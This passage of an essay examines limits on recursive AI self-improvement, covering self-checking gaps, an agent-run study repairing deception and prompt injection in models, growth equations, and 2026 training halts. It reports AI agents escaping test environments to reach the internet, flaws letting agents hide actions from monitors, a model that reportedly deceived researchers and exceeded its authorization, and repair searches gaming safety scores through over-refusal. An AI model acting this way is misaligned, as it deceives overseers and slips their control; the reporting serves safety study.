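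This may be because the model's answers become less varied. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If it gives four independent answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one is right, and a good checker can pick it out. If it gives the same answer four times, the chance is still 40%, and even a perfect checker can't raise it.

A model can also check answers too poorly to learn from harder problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments with puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A model with 4 billion weights taught itself to solve more of the puzzles with two or three people. For puzzles with six to eight people, it struggled to produce useful feedback without the correct answers. With larger models, self-training came closer to matching training with correct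 answers.

Eight people allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations of liars and truth-tellers, so a short program could check them all. The loop stalled because of the model's own judgement, and a better detector would have let it continue.

The gap between checking and solving doesn't always exist. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some research has found it only after additional training, and that how well checking works depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the models. It also reports that models tend to favour their own answers. A plateau may still be temporary, because anything that improves the checker more than the solver can widen the gap again.

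### Automated repair of ten failures

AI agents can now search for repairs to other models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

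For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and compared their scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still helped.

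Repairs can reduce a defect without removing it. On sycophancy, the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The researchers also ran audits in which one AI model invented new scenarios and graded the responses from 1 (safest) to 10. The score for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, improved from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception improved only from 7.5 to about 5.7.

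Each of these searches measured a single failure, so a repair could have made another one worse without anyone noticing. To look for such trade-offs, the researchers ran two week-long searches on larger models, with audits that scored ten failures together, some of them different from those in the earlier searches. The average score improved from 6.20 to 4.92 for one model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the other, and all ten failures became less severe in both. The second search levelled off with plenty of bad behaviour left: its best accepted version appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later attempts beat it.

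The study didn't measure failures outside its lists, and there is little reason to think the repairs fixed them. When agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. If a repair doesn't carry over to another test of the same failure, it seems even less likely to fix a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need a benchmark to work towards.

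In the week-long searches, the easiest way to raise a model's safety score was to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. For the first model, the best accepted version scored 21.61 on the combined measure of improvement, while the best version rejected for this reason scored 48.02.

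The ten main searches also included tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions. These tests were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. The score for following instructions fell in all ten searches, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the probability of ten falls would be about 1 in 1,000. Some searches used the same model, so they weren't fully independent, but a real loss still seems likely.

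One experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement, because a weaker model repaired a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%, so it also still had some of these failures.

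The study also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters for a system that improves itself by training, because each new round could bring back failures that an earlier round had repaired. KataGo kept its defences while it continued to train on games from earlier rounds. To find out whether repairs to language models also last, researchers would have to retest for old failures after each new round of training.

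## What do forecasts assume about where self-improvement stops?

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement mostly predict how fast AI systems will become more capable. Forecasters usually treat defects as a danger of fast progress rather than something that could slow it down. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they can fully build their own successors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The growth equations in these last two papers have no variable for defects.

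### When growth speeds up, fades or reaches a ceiling

Many of these forecasts adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *L* the amount of research labour. *A* then grows at the rate

δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is each researcher's productivity, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

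If AI systems do the research, *L* also depends on *A*, since more efficient algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. With a fixed number of computers, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

*A*^(1 + λ − β)

Growth speeds up in percentage terms if this exponent is above 1, which means that λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of *A* takes one year:

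| β | Exponent | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years |

When β is 0.3, even infinitely many doublings take only about 3.4 years in total, so the equation makes *A* infinite by then. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. When β is 1.3, growth slows but never stops, and *A* eventually passes any limit.

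To include a ceiling, forecasters have to add a term that slows growth as *A* approaches some level *K*. One common choice is

*kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

where *k* is the initial growth rate. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year, and the ceiling is 100. After three years *A* is 7.5, compared with 8 if there were no ceiling. After ten years it is 91 instead of 1,024. *A* gets closer and closer to 100 without reaching it, so this is convergence without an end. The first three years of data would hardly show whether there was a ceiling, just as early bug counts can't show whether a program's supply of defects is limited.

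Ord adds that each round of self-improvement takes time. If the first round took 24 months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, the loop can complete at most 12 rounds a year. A system that doubled its efficiency each round would still improve by a factor of 4,096 a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He describes a plausible path on which growth speeds up until rounds reach their minimum length, continues at a steady percentage rate, and finally levels off.

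He also shows that a quantity can become infinite at an ordinary stopping point. Suppose we measure capability by the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. A system that fails at one task in 100 scores about 100, and one that fails at one in 1,000 scores about 1,000. If the system stops failing at these tasks altogether, its score is infinite, even though it may still be slow or bad at other tasks.

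### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Their rough calculation follows a small improvement around the loop:

- In the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
- Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
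- The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points in turn raise research productivity by more than 1%, which is about 15% per full point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen gains of 9% multiply to about four, whereas sixteen gains of 15% would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough, though they seem to be getting stronger.

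This conclusion is fragile because the 15% threshold depends on research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling every year. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If instead research effort is more than tripling each year, the threshold rises. In a note published in July by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

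A self-improvement loop that can't sustain itself doesn't have to stop, because companies can keep improving their models by adding researchers and computers, as they have done so far.

### Limits and diminishing returns

Physical limits must eventually end growth. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expanding beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may also fall far short of what physics allows.

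Such limits may be too distant to affect forecasts for the next few decades, but others are close. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum speed, so it can become at most twice as fast. Ord adds that self-improvement might stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the initial system. Different systems could then stop at different levels, contrary to Yampolskiy's theory that they all converge.

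In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models research that gets harder as a system approaches a fixed limit. Stronger feedback gets the system there sooner but doesn't move the limit, though a new kind of AI could extend it. In his scenarios, which are illustrations rather than forecasts, going from 50% to 80% of the way takes 72 years without feedback and less than half a year with the strongest feedback.

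Progress could also fade long before it reaches any limit, because the easiest improvements come first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit.

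However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as improvements require more and more work. Suppose each improvement takes 50% more work than the last, but each new version of the system works twice as fast. Each improvement then takes only 75% as long as the one before. Diminishing returns slow progress down only if the work per improvement grows faster than the system's capacity to do it.

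### Friction and verification

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

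He also doubts that thousands of agents can work on one problem efficiently, since similar models tend to have similar ideas and people still have to supervise them. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole project becomes only ten times as fast.

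This is a good reason to doubt simple extrapolations, but the limit rises if AI takes over more of the work. If AI did 99% of it, the project could become 100 times as fast. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's progress every year. Lambert's straight-line forecast also has no stopping point.

Verification may be a tighter bottleneck. Suppose ten people can each check 20 proposed changes a week. If AI agents go from proposing 200 changes a week to 20,000, the system improves no faster unless the reviewers can pick out better changes or lower their standards. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a machine can check. He thinks that without such checks, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power.

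Much of AI research is easy to check, such as whether a change makes a model run faster. But Cunningham and colleagues expect verification to require far more resources for changes to a model's basic design. They think AI progress could accelerate on easily checked tasks, such as programming and mathematics, without accelerating on everything else. A system that is very good at those tasks might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with the rest. A better detector could also make verification easier directly, so finding more defects could speed up self-improvement rather than end it.

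### Where defects would enter the equations

Forecasters haven't worked out how finding defects would affect growth. It could take up research effort, produce gains of its own, or give people a reason to halt. One can extend the forecasters' equations to include these effects, but the results are only illustrations.

If half of all research labour goes into finding and repairing defects and λ is 0.8, *A* grows at 57% of its previous rate. In the fastest case in the table above, ten doublings then take 5.8 years instead of 3.3, but growth still speeds up because the exponent is still 1.5.

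The outcome changes if repairs take up a growing share of the work. If the share of labour left for new improvements halves each time *A* doubles, all the additional AI researchers work on defects, the exponent falls to 0.7, and growth fades. This resembles Belady and Lehman's model of a program so large that repairs take up all its developers' time. Developers could avoid this outcome by leaving harmless defects alone, as economic rules for ending software testing recommend.

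Burtsev's model comes closest to including this kind of loss. In his formula, improvements build on each other from one version to the next if

χ*a*/σ > 1

where *a* is how much an improvement would boost later research if nothing were lost, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Work that fails evaluation or can't run safely lowers χ. If *a* is 3, σ is 2.5 and 88% of the boost survives, the ratio is 1.06. If defects reduce that share to 80%, the ratio is 0.96, and the effect of each improvement dies away. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we don't know which side of 1 the real ratio is on.

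Repairing defects can also make a system more capable. Suppose bugs in the training software waste half of a company's computing power. Repairing them all doubles the company's efficiency, but those repairs can't produce any further gain. A stronger detector might find waste that the first one missed, and fixing it could start another burst of progress.

If people halt development whenever they find a serious defect, each halt lengthens a round of self-improvement. Suppose the time to design and train each new version falls from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, but testing and repair always take one month. The rounds then take 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months, and no round can take less than one month. By Ord's argument, this rules out infinite growth in a finite time. The halts don't limit how capable the system eventually becomes unless people decide not to restart.

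### The halts of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the pause to run a find-and-fix loop on its own defences, in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from restricted environments. The agents found unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its services. These flaws had allowed agents to move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, without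 knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

When OpenAI restarted, it said that it had repaired the weaknesses it found and had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. It didn't claim that no defects were left. This standard is deliberately much weaker than recognised completion, since a company that waited for a system without defects might never restart.

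On 22 October, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, described several more vulnerabilities they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

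OpenAI also scrapped a model because of its behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

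Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, less than two months later. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. So OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it soon released a successor that may be better at helping to build the next model.

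Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

People made all these decisions, and none of the halts happened because the models had run out of improvements. The halts also depended on someone noticing a problem. Better detection might have led to more halts, and weaker detection might have let GPT-6.1 Astra through.

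People can also stop AI development for reasons unrelated to defects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They conclude that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it is technically possible.
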